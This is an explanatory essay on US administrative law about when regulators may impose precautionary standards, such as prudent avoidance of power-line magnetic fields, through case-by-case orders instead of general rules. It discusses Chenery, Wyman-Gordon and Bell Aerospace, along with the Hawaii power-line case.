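# Precautionary Standards Without a General Rule: When Regulators May Act Case by Case Under Scientific Uncertainty

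## Rules, orders, licenses and precaution

Administrative law governs how government agencies make decisions. Sometimes an agency has to decide before scientists agree on the facts. Suppose a utility asks a state commission for permission to build a high-voltage power line past a row of houses. Residents fear that the line's electric and magnetic fields cause cancer, researchers disagree about whether they do, and the commission has no regulation on the subject. It still has to approve or refuse the line. May it order the utility to keep the fields away from people in this one case, without first writing a rule for all power lines?

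Under United States law, an agency with authority over a subject may generally develop a policy, including a protective one, while deciding a single application, unless a statute requires a rule first or proceeding case by case would be an abuse of discretion. The agency must also have enough evidence for the action it takes, and the amount required depends largely on the statute.

A precautionary standard is a protective limit or duty that a regulator imposes before anyone has proven the harm. It may be a number, such as a maximum field strength at the edge of a utility's land, or an instruction, such as routing a power line around a school if the detour costs little. A regulator can set either kind in a general rule or in the decision of a single case.

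### Rules, orders and licenses in federal law

The vocabulary of rules and orders comes from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which President Truman signed in June 1946. Its definitions are in section 551 of title 5 of the United States Code, reproduced in the National Archives' *Administrative Procedure Act*. A rule is a statement by which an agency carries out, interprets or lays down law or policy for the future, and it may be "of general or particular applicability". Rulemaking is an agency's process for formulating, amending or repealing a rule. An order is a final disposition "in a matter other than rule making but including licensing", and adjudication is the process that leads to an order. Adjudication is therefore something of a residual category, and it need not look like a trial.

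The same section defines a license as a permit, certificate, approval, registration or any "other form of permission". Licensing includes granting, denying, suspending, revoking and "conditioning" a license. A federal agency is therefore adjudicating when it grants a permit on condition that the builder takes a safety precaution, even though the condition governs only the builder's future conduct. The federal Act does not bind a state utilities commission, but state legislatures have passed their own procedure acts, often with very similar definitions.

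Justia's *5 U.S.C. § 553* (2023) sets out the current minimum procedure for rulemaking, known as notice and comment. The agency publishes a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, giving the legal authority for the proposal and either its substance or a description of the issues. Since July 2023 the notice must also point to a plain-language summary of no more than 100 words. Interested persons may then submit written data, views or arguments, and the agency decides whether to hear anyone in person. After considering these submissions, the agency publishes the final rule with a concise statement of its basis and purpose, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect. Interested persons may also petition the agency to issue, amend or repeal a rule.

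The procedure does not apply at all to matters involving a military or foreign affairs function, or to public grants, benefits and contracts. Interpretative rules and general statements of policy need no notice or comment unless another statute requires them. An agency may also skip both steps for good cause, if it finds them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest" and gives its reasons.

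The procedure required for an order varies far more. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies agency procedure, explains the difference in its *Administrative Procedure Act*. If another statute requires a decision "on the record after opportunity for an agency hearing", the adjudication is formal: the agency must hold a trial-type hearing, usually before an administrative law judge, let the parties cross-examine witnesses, and decide on the hearing record alone. All other adjudication is informal. The Administrative Procedure Act requires almost no procedure for it, and ACUS describes it as by far the most common form of government action. A federal agency that puts a precaution into an order instead of a rule may therefore give the affected company much more process than notice and comment would, or much less.

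Many state laws call an adjudication with a hearing, evidence and parties a contested case. The parties are typically the applicant and any outsiders the agency allows to intervene. They submit testimony and cross-examine each other's witnesses, and the agency then enters findings of fact and conclusions of law, which a party can challenge in court. In *Application of Hawaiian Electric Co., Inc.* (1996), the Supreme Court of Hawai`i let a utilities commission adopt a precautionary policy in a single power-line case, and it counted cross-examination among the advantages the line's opponents had enjoyed. People who comment on a proposed rule normally cannot cross-examine witnesses.

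The main argument for rules concerns parties outside the case being decided. H2O's *Choice of Procedures*, a note in an online law casebook, says that rulemaking lets the public take part, puts all regulated companies on notice and binds them to the same obligations, while adjudication lets an agency deal with problems it did not foresee. The next utility to apply for a line will be subject to the policy from the first utility's case, even though it may have had no part in that case.

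### Where the line between rule and order blurs

The words "or particular" in the APA's definition of a rule cause most of the difficulty, because they allow a statement about one company to be a rule, although in ordinary speech a rule is general. The notice provision confirms that Congress had such rules in mind, because it excuses an agency from publishing notice in the Federal Register if the agency names the persons subject to the rule and they receive notice directly. According to ACUS, the drafters apparently wanted the flexible procedures of rulemaking to cover actions like setting a railroad's or utility's rates or approving a corporate reorganization.

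Read literally, the phrase "particular applicability and future effect" would cover adjudication too. An order that allows one utility to build one line, on conditions, applies to a particular party and has future effect. Hawaii's legislature copied the phrase, and the Supreme Court of Hawai`i declined to read it literally for this reason. The court looked instead at how general the decision's effect was. It described rulemaking as essentially legislative, concerned with policy and predictions about the future, and adjudication as settling the rights and liabilities of particular persons, often on disputed facts. Licensing does not fit neatly into either category, since a permit governs future conduct and may depend on policy as much as on fact. Congress resolved this in federal law by defining orders to include licensing.

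Two older tax cases from Denver illustrate better what courts treat as general and what they treat as individual. Both concern the Constitution's guarantee of due process and were decided before the APA existed.

In *Londoner v. Denver* (1908), the city had paved a street and charged the cost to the lots that benefited. Its charter promised that the city council would hear any owner who objected in writing within 30 days. A group of owners filed eleven objections, including that the city had charged individual lots more than the paving was worth to them. The council met in a special session without telling the owners, recorded that nobody had objected to how it divided the cost, and confirmed the charges. The U.S. Supreme Court held the assessment void because an owner had a right to support written objections "by argument however brief, and, if need be, by proof, however informal". But the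 Court saw no need for a hearing on the earlier decisions to pave the street and create the paving district.

*Bi-Metallic Investment Co. v. State Board of Equalization*, decided seven years later, arose after state tax boards raised the valuation of all taxable property in Denver by 40 percent without hearing any owner. This time the owner who sued lost. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, who had dissented in *Londoner*, wrote the opinion, which H2O's *Introduction to the APA (and Background Constitutional Norms)* prints next to the earlier one. Where a rule of conduct reaches more than a few people, Holmes wrote, "it is impracticable that every one should have a direct voice in its adoption". He said their protection lies in their power over the officials who make the rule. He distinguished *Londoner* as involving a relatively small number of people who were exceptionally affected, "in each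 case upon individual grounds".

The number of people affected is only part of the distinction between rules and orders. The 40 percent increase rested on a single claim, that assessors had undervalued Denver as a whole, and no owner's circumstances were more relevant to it than another's. The paving charge, by contrast, depended on how much each lot had gained. A power-line application is mostly individual in the same way, because it concerns a particular route, the houses near it and the price of a detour. But if the commission explains its decision by announcing that it will avoid exposing people to fields wherever avoidance is cheap, it has stated a principle for every line in the state in an order about one line.

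Matthew Stephenson, a law professor, argues that an agency's order often contains a statement that meets the APA's definition of a rule, even though lawyers are taught to treat rules and orders as separate categories. He calls these statements *Embedded Rules*, and they usually appear in the part of the order that explains its legal basis. Most of them only interpret existing law or announce how the agency means to use its discretion, so they would not need notice and comment anyway. The harder cases are statements that create a new duty. Stephenson doubts that a hearing makes up for the missing comments, because hearings are meant to be fair to the parties, while comment periods collect views from the public. He would require notice and comment for a new duty even when it appears in an order, unless the agency can show good cause for skipping them. Since the Supreme Court's *Chenery* decision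 of 1947, the prevailing doctrine has given agencies considerably more freedom than he would.

### The origin of prudent avoidance

The best-known precaution in power-line cases is prudent avoidance, which means reducing a possible but unproven exposure where doing so is practical and fairly cheap. It came from work at Carnegie Mellon University on the 60 Hz fields around U.S. power lines, house wiring and appliances. A House subcommittee had asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical subjects, to review the health effects of high-voltage lines, and OTA gave the job to the university. *Biological Effects of Power Frequency Electric and Magnetic Fields* (Nair, Morgan and Florig, 1989) presents the results. Parts of its policy discussion had already appeared in a trade journal in 1988.

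OTA issued the study as a background paper, with a note that the findings were the authors' own. The paper's foreword called the health research "preliminary and inconclusive". The newsletter Microwave News (1989) nevertheless attributed the paper to OTA when the paper came out on June 19.

The Carnegie Mellon group had first tried ordinary risk analysis, funded by the Department of Energy, but made almost no progress. According to the Office of Technology Assessment paper, nobody could define a dose. Researchers did not know which attribute of a field might do harm, and some experiments suggested that effects might not increase steadily with field strength. Regulators can usually assume that more of a harmful chemical is worse, but the same assumption was unsafe for fields. The group built several models, each using a different plausible relationship between exposure and effect, and these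 gave so many possible outcomes that they were useless for policy.

By then, several states had set maximum field strengths for transmission lines anyway. Nair, Morgan and Florig thought the science could not support these limits as safety standards and worried that they might give people a false sense of protection. They also suspected that some of the numbers were arbitrary. Ordinary safety concerns already ruled out electric fields much above 10 kilovolts per meter, and fields much below 1 kilovolt per meter were common elsewhere, so the states had only a tenfold range from which to pick a figure.

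They laid out five options. A regulator could wait for better science, or publish information and do nothing more. It could set a safety limit based on what they called the "fiction" that a review of the science supported it. It could try to make exposure from transmission lines similar to what people get from other sources. Or it could choose prudent avoidance, which they defined as looking systematically for ways to keep people out of 60 Hz fields from all sources and adopting only those that look like prudent investments, given their cost and the current understanding of the risk.

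They used diet as an illustration. Many people eat more fiber because it may help prevent some cancers, but reasonable people do not rent a helicopter to fly high-fiber bread to a ski resort. To set a limit on spending to avoid exposure, they started from what society spends to prevent deaths from known risks. They reasoned that it made no sense to spend more per exposure avoided than society spends per death avoided, and concluded that up to some thousands of dollars per person might be justifiable. Routing a new line away from houses could meet that test, but tearing out and rebuilding old lines usually could not.

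They preferred to put this into practice with a fee. The utility would pay a fixed sum for each person living within a set distance of a new line, so it would save money by making any detour that cost less than the fees it avoided. At $2,000 a person, a detour that spared 40 people would be worth up to $80,000. If there was no fee, they accepted that a field-strength limit could serve as prudent avoidance, provided that the regulator openly said the number did not mark a safe level. A limit could therefore be defensible as a precaution even if it was not defensible as a safety standard.

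The group also expected that if a maker of electric blankets redesigned them to reduce the fields, leukemia patients would sue and offer the redesign as proof that the old blankets had caused their disease.

Congress authorized a federal research program on power-line electric and magnetic fields in 1992, and the National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences delivered its report, *Health Effects from Exposure to Power-Line Frequency Electric and Magnetic Fields*, in May 1999. Commissions deciding applications in the meantime had to do so without the report.

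### Three separate questions

A commission that wants to impose prudent avoidance on one utility faces three easily confused legal questions. The first is whether the legislature has authorized it to act against this hazard while the harm is only suspected. The second is whether it may use that authority in an individual order or must write a rule first. The third is whether the evidence is enough to support its decision. In arbitrary-and-capricious review, courts check whether the agency considered the relevant facts and explained its decision. The burden of proof determines who loses when the studies are inconclusive.

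An agency can meet one of these requirements and fail another. A commission whose statute lets it consider only a line's cost and the need for it cannot act on health effects, however strong the studies. An agency with the power to act and good studies may still lose because its statute requires it to adopt rules before issuing permits. And a commission that was free to proceed by order may be unable to justify the cost of a condition on a particular line.

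Scientific disagreement helps an agency justify proceeding case by case, because an agency that does not yet understand a hazard has a good reason not to fix a general rule. The Hawaii court accepted that reason. But the same disagreement leaves the agency with less evidence to justify the burden it places on an individual applicant. Prudent avoidance eases this difficulty by keeping the burden small. An inexpensive condition arguably needs less proof than an expensive one, though a legislature can set a higher standard of proof.

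## How far an agency may make policy in individual cases

When a statute lets an agency act by either rule or order, the agency can usually choose between them. The Supreme Court established this in a securities dispute that reached it twice, in the decisions known as *Chenery I* and *Chenery II*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the securities markets, had refused to let a company's managers profit from shares they had bought honestly.

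### The managers' preferred stock

In the Supreme Court case *SEC v. Chenery Corp* (1943), Justice Felix Frankfurter described the Federal Water Service Corporation as a typical utility holding company, with shares in water, gas and electric companies in thirteen states and one foreign country. The Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935 required the SEC to look for ways to simplify such companies, and Federal's management filed a reorganization plan in November 1937, followed by several more. While the SEC was considering them, sixteen officers and directors bought about 7.5 percent of Federal's preferred stock, which ranks ahead of common stock for dividends. The fourth plan would have converted preferred shares into common stock of a new company, giving the managers more than 10 percent of that stock.

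The SEC would not approve the plan on those terms. It reasoned that managers of a company in reorganization are fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to put others' interests first, and may not trade in its stock. In September 1941 it approved an amended plan over the managers' objections. The managers had to surrender their shares for what they had paid plus the dividends accumulated since, while the other preferred shareholders received the new stock.

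The managers won the first time because the SEC had based its order on principles that it believed courts had already established, and the Supreme Court found that courts had not established them. Judges did not forbid officers to buy their company's stock merely because they were officers, and the SEC had expressly declined to find that these managers had misused their position. Frankfurter accepted that the SEC might have justified the same order from its own understanding of the 1935 Act. But it had not done so, and a court may uphold an agency's order only on the grounds the agency gave. The Court applied this principle again in *Calcutt v. FDIC* in 2023, and even scholars who want to cut back *Chenery II* accept it. Under this principle, a commission that orders a detour on the ground that magnetic fields cause cancer cannot later defend the order as a low-cost precaution against a risk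 that may not exist.

In February 1945 the SEC again refused to convert the managers' shares, this time relying on the language of the 1935 Act. It found that the conversion would not be "fair and equitable" and would be "detrimental to the public interest". When the Supreme Court took up the case again in 1947, the managers argued that the SEC could not deny them the profit by an order in their own case, since it had found no conscious wrongdoing. They said it could only write a general rule against such purchases, and that the rule could not apply retroactively to theirs.

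Justice Frank Murphy, writing for the majority, answered that the SEC had to grant or deny the application before it, and could do so only by an order, whether or not it had ever written a rule on the subject. If the proposal conflicted with the statute, the SEC would have been wrong to approve it just because no regulation covered the matter. Most licensing works the same way. A utilities commission must decide the applications it receives, and if its statute requires it to protect the public, the lack of a regulation on magnetic fields does not relieve it of that duty.

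Murphy then wrote that an agency needs to decide case by case when it could not reasonably have foreseen a problem, when it has too little experience with the problem to turn a tentative judgment into a rule, or when the problem is too specialized and varied for any general rule to cover. He concluded that the choice between rule and order "lies primarily in the informed discretion of the administrative agency". A regulator facing a suspected hazard can usually claim inexperience, and often variety as well, since power lines, for example, differ in their routes and in who lives near them.

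Murphy still preferred rules to case-by-case decisions. Unlike a court, an agency can make law for the future by writing rules, and he thought agencies should fill the gaps in a statute that way "as much as possible". He objected only to making this a rigid requirement.

The managers also objected to retroactivity, since they had bought their shares before anyone had announced a standard against such purchases. Murphy replied that every case of first impression has some retroactive effect, whether a court or an agency decides it, and that judges should weigh this effect against the harm of a result contrary to the statute.

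The standard the Court upheld was itself a kind of precaution. The SEC conceded that the managers had acted in good faith, but it argued that managers who buy stock during a reorganization are tempted to keep its market price low and have many ways of doing so, and that investors could suffer even if nobody intended it. It also thought that proving a particular purchase had done no harm was practically impossible, so it refused the profit regardless of motive. The Court held that the possibility of harm to investors "is not a fanciful one" and that this gave the SEC a reasonable basis for its judgment. The comparison with a scientific hazard is limited, because nobody disputed the facts about Federal's managers and the SEC could draw on long experience with utility companies when it judged the risk of temptation. A commission judging whether weak magnetic fields cause leukemia has no comparable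 experience.

Justice Robert Jackson dissented, and Frankfurter joined him. Jackson wrote that the order took valuable property from particular people, while others who had bought the same shares at the same time and price could keep and convert theirs. He mocked the majority for deferring to the SEC's accumulated experience with a problem that, by the majority's own account, it had never met before. He pointed out that the SEC had not even announced a general standard. In a note to its opinion, it had said that a fixed rule might be unfair, for example to managers who had paid more for their shares than the shares turned out to be worth, or who had bought a few incidentally. Jackson concluded that the SEC could take such shares or overlook them as it liked, which he called "administrative authoritarianism".

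This last objection is harder to answer than the others. The majority defended case-by-case decisions on the assumption that principles would develop from one case to the next, but an agency can avoid developing any by leaving its reasons open-ended. Murphy offered judicial review as a check, but under the 1935 Act's broad wording a court could reverse only if the SEC had plainly abused its discretion.

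### A standard that skipped the parties

The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which supervises union elections, has used this freedom more than most agencies. ACUS (1991) noted that the Board had made policy almost entirely by deciding cases, although Congress had given it rulemaking power more than half a century earlier and other major agencies had turned to rules.

In its 1966 Excelsior Underwear decision, the Board considered two companies where unions had lost elections after being refused the names and addresses of the employees entitled to vote. The Board invited selected employer groups and trade unions to file briefs and argue the issue. It then declared that employers must file a list of these names and addresses within seven days after an election is approved or directed. The requirement covered all elections directed or agreed to more than 30 days after the decision, but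 the Board did not apply it to the companies in the case.

Another company, Wyman-Gordon, later refused a Board order to supply a list of its employees' names, and both unions lost the election. The Board ordered a new election, and when the company refused again, the Board went to court to enforce a subpoena for the names. The Supreme Court decided *NLRB v. Wyman-Gordon Co.* in 1969 without a majority opinion.

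| Justices | Did the Board adopt the list requirement lawfully in *Excelsior*? | Did Wyman-Gordon have to hand over the list? |
|---|---|---|
| Fortas, Warren, Stewart, White | No | Yes |
| Black, Brennan, Marshall | Yes | Yes |
| Douglas | No | No |
| Harlan | No | No |

Seven Justices therefore voted to enforce the subpoena, but six thought that the Board had broken the APA three years earlier.

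Their reason comes from the APA's definitions, under which an order disposes of a matter and a rule has future effect. The companies in *Excelsior* were the only ones the Board could properly bind by an order in that case, and the Board had excused them. Its list requirement resolved nothing between the parties and applied only to companies that had not taken part. Justice Abe Fortas, writing for four Justices, saw this as legislation by a procedure the Board had invented. The Board had published no notice in the Federal Register and had told only selected organizations that the question was open. Justice John Marshall Harlan thought the 30-day delay was enough to make the requirement a rule.

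Fortas nevertheless enforced the subpoena. He reasoned that Wyman-Gordon did not have to obey *Excelsior* but did have to obey the Board's order to Wyman-Gordon itself, which the Board had the authority to issue. An agency may announce policy in the cases it decides, and later parties may expect it to follow the same course, but the announcement does not bind them as a regulation would.

Harlan found this unrealistic. The Board's regional office had refused to consider Wyman-Gordon's arguments against the list, saying that the Board had already rejected them in *Excelsior* and that the office was bound by that decision. It had treated the earlier decision as if it were a regulation. Harlan argued that, under the principle of *Chenery I*, the Court should have sent the case back for the Board to consider those arguments. Fortas replied that the outcome was certain and a remand would be an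 "idle and useless formality". Harlan's argument is stronger. If an announcement in an earlier order is only a precedent, the next party must have a real chance to argue against it, and Wyman-Gordon did not get one.

Justice Hugo Black, who thought the Board had acted lawfully, argued that an agency often cannot know until the end of a case whether it would be fair to apply a new requirement to the parties. If it decides that this would be unfair, the plurality's view requires it either to start again with a rulemaking or to impose the requirement on them anyway. Harlan answered that an agency spares the parties only when the new requirement upsets settled expectations, which is when it most needs comments from everyone affected. As an example of what comments can do, Justice William Douglas described the Federal Highway Administration's proposed rules on where to build freeways. Every state's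 governor appeared or sent someone, and the agency revised the rules before issuing them.

*Wyman-Gordon* gives agencies an awkward incentive to apply a new standard immediately, because sparing the company before them makes the order look more like a rule. A commission takes fairly little legal risk if it applies a field limit to the power line it is deciding on and says that it expects to reason the same way next time. It takes a greater risk if it approves the line as proposed and announces that a limit will apply to all applications from next year.

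### The buyers at Bell Aerospace

The Supreme Court settled much of the remaining doubt in *National Labor Relations Board v. Bell Aerospace Company* (1974). A union asked to represent 25 buyers at an aerospace plant in Wheatfield, New York. The buyers chose suppliers, negotiated prices, and could place orders of less than $5,000 on their own signature. The company objected that they were managerial employees and that the labor statute did not protect managers. The Board ruled that the statute did cover managers, unless union membership would create a conflict of interest in labor relations. The buyers voted 15 to 9 for the union.

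The court of appeals held that Congress had excluded all managerial employees, and the Supreme Court agreed. That left open whether these buyers were managers. The court of appeals thought the Board would need rulemaking to find that they were not, because the Board had held the opposite about buyers in a long line of decisions.

In *NLRB v. Bell Aerospace*, the Supreme Court held that the National Labor Relations Board could use adjudication to decide whether a company's buyers were covered by the labor act. Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the majority that *Chenery II* and *Wyman-Gordon* "make plain" that the Board may announce new principles in an adjudication, and that the choice of method "lies in the first instance within the Board's discretion". He added that relying on adjudication might sometimes be an abuse of discretion, but he did not say when. It was not one here, he reasoned,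 because tens of thousands of businesses employed buyers, probably hundreds of thousands in all, and their duties varied so much between companies that a general standard would have been of little use. The Board therefore had reason to move cautiously. A rulemaking would have let it hear from all of industry and labor, but the company and its buyers would have a full hearing, and the Board could reasonably decide that this would give it enough information.

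The possible harm to companies that had relied on the old decisions did not change his mind, because nobody had shown that it would be large. The Board was not imposing new liability for past acts done in good-faith reliance on its statements, and the case involved no fines or damages.

The Court also decided less in *Bell Aerospace* than agencies sometimes claim. It expressly declined to consider whether the Board should have used rulemaking for its broad new test for managers, since that test was wrong anyway. It approved case-by-case decisions on the duties of particular employees, a question close to the varied problems Murphy had in mind in 1947. A power line's route resembles the buyers' duties much more than a single numerical limit for all lines does, although the freedom to announce "new principles" is broad enough to cover such a limit.

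### Where lower courts have found an abuse

Lower courts have since had to work out what would count as an abuse of discretion. The best-known attempt is *Ford Motor Co. v. FTC* (1981), decided by the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states. Francis Ford, a car dealer in Oregon, repossessed cars from customers who fell behind on their payments. It credited the customers with the wholesale value less its expenses, then resold the cars at retail prices and kept the difference. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found this to be an unfair practice and ordered the dealer to stop.

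The Ninth Circuit set the order aside. It held that an agency may use adjudication to enforce existing law against particular violations when the wider impact will be relatively small, but must use rulemaking to change the law and establish rules that apply widely. Other dealers did business the same way, so the court treated the order as a rule for the whole industry.

The *Ford* test is hard to reconcile with the Supreme Court's decisions. In 1945 the SEC applied what Murphy called "a new standard of conduct", which mattered to every holding company in reorganization. The Board's decision on buyers could have affected thousands of businesses. Almost any reasoned order in a regulated industry changes the law a little and matters to competitors, so the test would leave agencies very little room to make policy by order if courts applied it strictly.

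The Ninth Circuit later read *Ford* more narrowly. In *Union Flights v. FAA* (1992), it said that adjudication can be an abuse of discretion in two situations. The first is when an agency uses it to get around the APA, for example by amending a recently amended rule or bypassing a rulemaking already under way. The second is when an agency's sudden change of direction causes undue hardship to people who relied on its earlier policy. Under this reading, the number of companies an order will influence is no longer a separate test. That fits *Bell Aerospace* better, since Powell had also considered reliance and what the change would cost.

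A commission's record therefore matters when it imposes a precaution in an individual case. If it opened a rulemaking on magnetic fields, received objections, and then put the same limit into one utility's permit while the rulemaking was still pending, the utility could reasonably argue that the commission was evading the rulemaking. If the commission had never addressed the subject, there would be no rule to amend, no proceeding to bypass and no earlier policy for anyone to have relied on. It is somewhat odd that a regulator that has done nothing should be freer than one that has started to consult, but this follows from treating the abuse as evasion.

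Courts seldom find that an agency has crossed these limits. Deacon (2024), in *Chenery II Revisited*, calls such decisions "few and far between" and says that law students learn not to be quick to see a violation. He cites Ronald Levin, who remarked in 2004 on how few there were. A company challenging a permit condition will usually do better to attack the evidence for it, or the agency's explanation, than to argue that the agency should have written a rule.

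### Retroactive effect and fair notice

A court may accept an agency's choice to proceed by order but still refuse to let the agency apply a new standard to past conduct. The leading test comes from *Retail, Wholesale and Department Store Union v. NLRB*, a 1972 decision of the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. A Coca-Cola bottler had not given returning strikers preference for jobs that opened after a strike, and the Board's decisions at the time did not require it to. The Board then changed its position in another company's case, applied the new position to the bottler, and ordered it to give the strikers back pay. The court refused to enforce the back pay order.

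It weighed five factors that courts still use. They ask whether the agency is facing the issue for the first time, whether the new standard departs abruptly from established practice or only fills a gap in unsettled law, how far the party relied on the old standard, how heavy a burden the retroactive order places on it, and how strongly the statute's purpose favors applying the new standard. These factors elaborate the balancing in Justice Murphy's 1947 opinion. The D.C. Circuit later simplified the test by letting agencies routinely apply clarifications and new applications of existing law retroactively, while doubting only orders that replace a reasonably clear old rule with a new one.

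Most permit conditions are easy to uphold. A utility that applies to build a line has not built it yet, so a condition on the route affects only what it does next. The utility may have bought land or finished its designs, and this reliance carries some weight, particularly if the commission has approved many similar lines without comment. The bottler, by contrast, had to pay for past decisions that were lawful when it made them.

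Fair notice is a separate protection with a constitutional basis. An agency may not penalize a party that could not have known what the agency expected. *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012) concerned three broadcasts that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses broadcasters, had found indecent. Two were live award shows on Fox in 2002 and 2003 in which a celebrity swore, and the third was a 2003 episode of *NYPD Blue* on ABC that briefly showed a woman's naked body. In 2004, while deciding a complaint about a different award show, the FCC stopped tolerating isolated expletives. It then applied the stricter policy to the earlier broadcasts and fined ABC and its affiliated stations a total of about $1.24 million.

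The Supreme Court set the findings aside without a dissent. Fox had paid no fine, but the FCC could count the finding against it in later proceedings, and the Court thought this was enough to require advance notice. The Court did not decide whether the stricter policy violated the First Amendment, and it left the FCC free to apply or revise that policy. In 2009, earlier in the same litigation, the Court had upheld the FCC's reasons for changing course. The FCC had therefore made its policy lawfully in an individual case, and it lost because it had punished broadcasters for conduct before the change.

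An applicant for a license rarely needs this protection, because it learns of the condition before it has to comply and can contest the condition or decide not to build. The problem is serious if the agency refuses an application under a standard it first revealed in the refusal, after the applicant had spent heavily to satisfy a different one. Manufacturers of flavored e-cigarettes made this kind of complaint against the Food and Drug Administration in *FDA v. Wages and White Lion* (2025), and the Supreme Court rejected it.

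### The dispute over *Chenery II*

Criticism of the *Chenery II* doctrine has sharpened in recent years. Deacon quotes law professors Kristin Hickman and Aaron Nielson, who borrowed a court's phrase to call creating a duty and then applying it to past conduct "literally Orwellian." Don McGahn, as White House Counsel, wanted the doctrine limited to protect individual liberty.

Lawson and Postell (2023) make the fullest attack in *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*. They argue that lawyers read the 1947 decision too broadly. Only four Justices signed Murphy's opinion, while one concurred in the result without an opinion, two dissented and two took no part. They also think that Murphy's sentence about informed discretion, read in context, has limits that later courts have forgotten.

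The count of votes is correct but no longer matters much, because five Justices signed the *Bell Aerospace* opinion, which quoted Murphy's reasoning at length and relied on it. Black's opinion for three Justices in *Wyman-Gordon* had relied on it too. The argument from context is better. Murphy preferred rules where possible, and when he wrote that an agency must be able to proceed case by case, he was referring to the situations he had just described. A court could reasonably limit an agency to those situations and ask it to show that the problem was unforeseen, new to it or too varied for a rule. A regulator acting early on an uncertain hazard could probably show this, but one that had imposed the same condition in thirty permits over ten years would find it much harder.

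Lawson and Postell's constitutional argument would change more. They argue that Congress can delegate only power that it has, and that it may make general laws but may not deprive a particular person of property by deciding that person's case. So even if Congress may delegate some lawmaking to agencies, it cannot authorize them to take someone's property under a standard they create in that person's case. A trial-type hearing does not solve this problem, because in their view due process concerns the source of the standard as well as the quality of the hearing.

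Their claim rests on what they take to be the Constitution's original meaning, and they concede that a litigant who argued it directly under current doctrine would be "quixotic at best". It covers only orders that deprive someone of life, liberty or property, and they accept that most agency adjudications, which concern government benefits, are constitutional. Because of this constitutional concern, they want courts to read statutes narrowly and presume that Congress did not give an agency power to make law by adjudication. *Why the Court Should Reexamine Administrative Law's Chenery II Doctrine* (Lawson and Postell 2023), a working paper that the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University published a few months earlier, makes the same case. It adds no independent support because it is a draft of the same article.

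The argument depends on distinguishing a new standard from a new application of an old one, which *Chenery* shows can be difficult. The 1935 Act already required reorganizations to be "fair and equitable", so the SEC could fairly say that it had applied this standard to new facts, and Jackson could fairly say that it had invented a prohibition. Lawson and Postell partly acknowledge the difficulty, suggesting that courts treat some orders as interpretations of a statute, subject to the usual checks on legal error and unfair surprise, and others as containing the embedded rules that Stephenson described. It is also unclear how far the argument applies to licensing. The managers in *Chenery* lost the value of shares they already owned. A company refused permission to do something it never had a right to do loses less, and a landowner refused a permit to build on land already bought falls somewhere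 in between.

Deacon, who teaches law at the University of Michigan, would move in the other direction on procedure. He argues that a court should never set aside an order merely because the agency should have used rulemaking, unless the agency's own statute requires a rule. He thinks rulemaking is quite plausibly better in many circumstances, but that policymaking by order is unavoidable. An agency must give reasons for its decisions and treat similar cases alike, so the reasons it gives one company become its policy toward the next. Often the agency has never consciously chosen between a rule and an order. Courts that tried to police the choice would struggle to find a workable test, and might discourage agencies from explaining themselves fully.

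Deacon would instead have courts ask whether the policy is the product of reasoned decision-making and consistent with the law. The same review would cover retroactivity. If the statute lets an agency decide whether to apply a new policy to the parties, the agency would have to explain its decision and show that it had considered milder options, such as an order without a fine or one that applied only to future conduct. He would also abandon the limit that six Justices supported in *Wyman-Gordon*, so that an agency could announce a policy without applying it to the company in the case. Due process would still limit agencies where liberty or property is at stake.

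His proposal answers much of Jackson's complaint. An agency that penalized one company and overlooked another would have to explain the difference, and a court could reject an explanation that ignored the first company's reliance. The proposal does less for people outside the case. A reviewing court looks mainly at the record the parties made, and the parties may have had no interest in raising the points that matter most to the next applicant or to residents along a different route. Douglas's freeway example shows what an agency can miss as a result. Deacon's reasons for accepting the loss are strongest in licensing, where the agency must decide the application whether or not it has consulted anyone else. They are weaker when an agency chooses whom to prosecute and could as easily have proposed a rule first.

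Recent decisions have not overturned *Chenery II*, but some affect which cases agencies can hear and how courts review their orders. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that people from whom the SEC seeks civil penalties for fraud are entitled to a jury trial, so some cases can no longer be decided in agency hearings. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court told judges to decide for themselves what a statute means instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of it. A new principle that an agency announces in an order may therefore be harder to defend in court if it interprets the agency's statute. If Congress gave the agency discretion, as it did with the words "fair and equitable", judges still review how the agency used it.

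A decision from January 2025 comes close to the approach Deacon favors. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had petitioned the SEC to write rules on when digital assets count as securities. The SEC refused in a brief letter while it was bringing enforcement cases against companies in the industry. In *Coinbase v. SEC*, the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit declined to order a rulemaking because the SEC was generally free to proceed case by case. But it found the SEC's explanation for the refusal inadequate and sent the matter back for a better one. Judge Stephanos Bibas, concurring, doubted that the industry had received fair notice of what the law required. A company that prefers a general rule to a series of orders can likewise petition for one, and the agency must then explain any refusal well enough for a court to review it.

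## Prudent avoidance of power-line fields in Hawaii, California and Connecticut

In 1996 the Supreme Court of Hawai`i applied the federal cases on rules and orders to a hazard that scientists could neither confirm nor rule out. It upheld the state Public Utilities Commission's approval of a power line on Oahu, although the commission had never written a regulation on the magnetic fields around power lines or on when utilities should bury the lines. The commission had addressed both subjects only when deciding individual applications. Regulators in California and Connecticut adopted a similar precaution for all new lines at once and told utilities roughly how much to spend on it.

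### The Waiau line

In March 1992 the Hawaiian Electric Company asked the commission for permission to spend about $31 million on two overhead 138-kilovolt lines. The lines would run about 7.8 miles from a planned substation at Ewa Nui to the company's Waiau power plant and help supply the growing population of the Ewa plains. Design changes later reduced the estimate to $29.9 million, including $5.3 million for easements, the rights to run lines over other people's land. The company also asked to spend about $5.7 million to bury smaller lines along Kamehameha Highway.

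The commission reviewed the project because one of its general orders required utilities to submit any project costing more than $500,000. If the commission found that a project went well beyond what the utility would need, the utility could not add the excess to its rate base, the investment that customers pay for through their rates. A statute also required a public hearing before the commission could approve an overhead line of 46 kilovolts or more through a residential area.

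That hearing took place in Waipahu in May 1992. The company planned steel poles about 100 feet high. Speakers objected to the look of the line, electromagnetic radiation and the likely fall in property values, and many wanted the company to put the lines underground. The commission later admitted a neighborhood association and a group of residents and electricity customers as parties, although they had asked to join almost a year after the case began.

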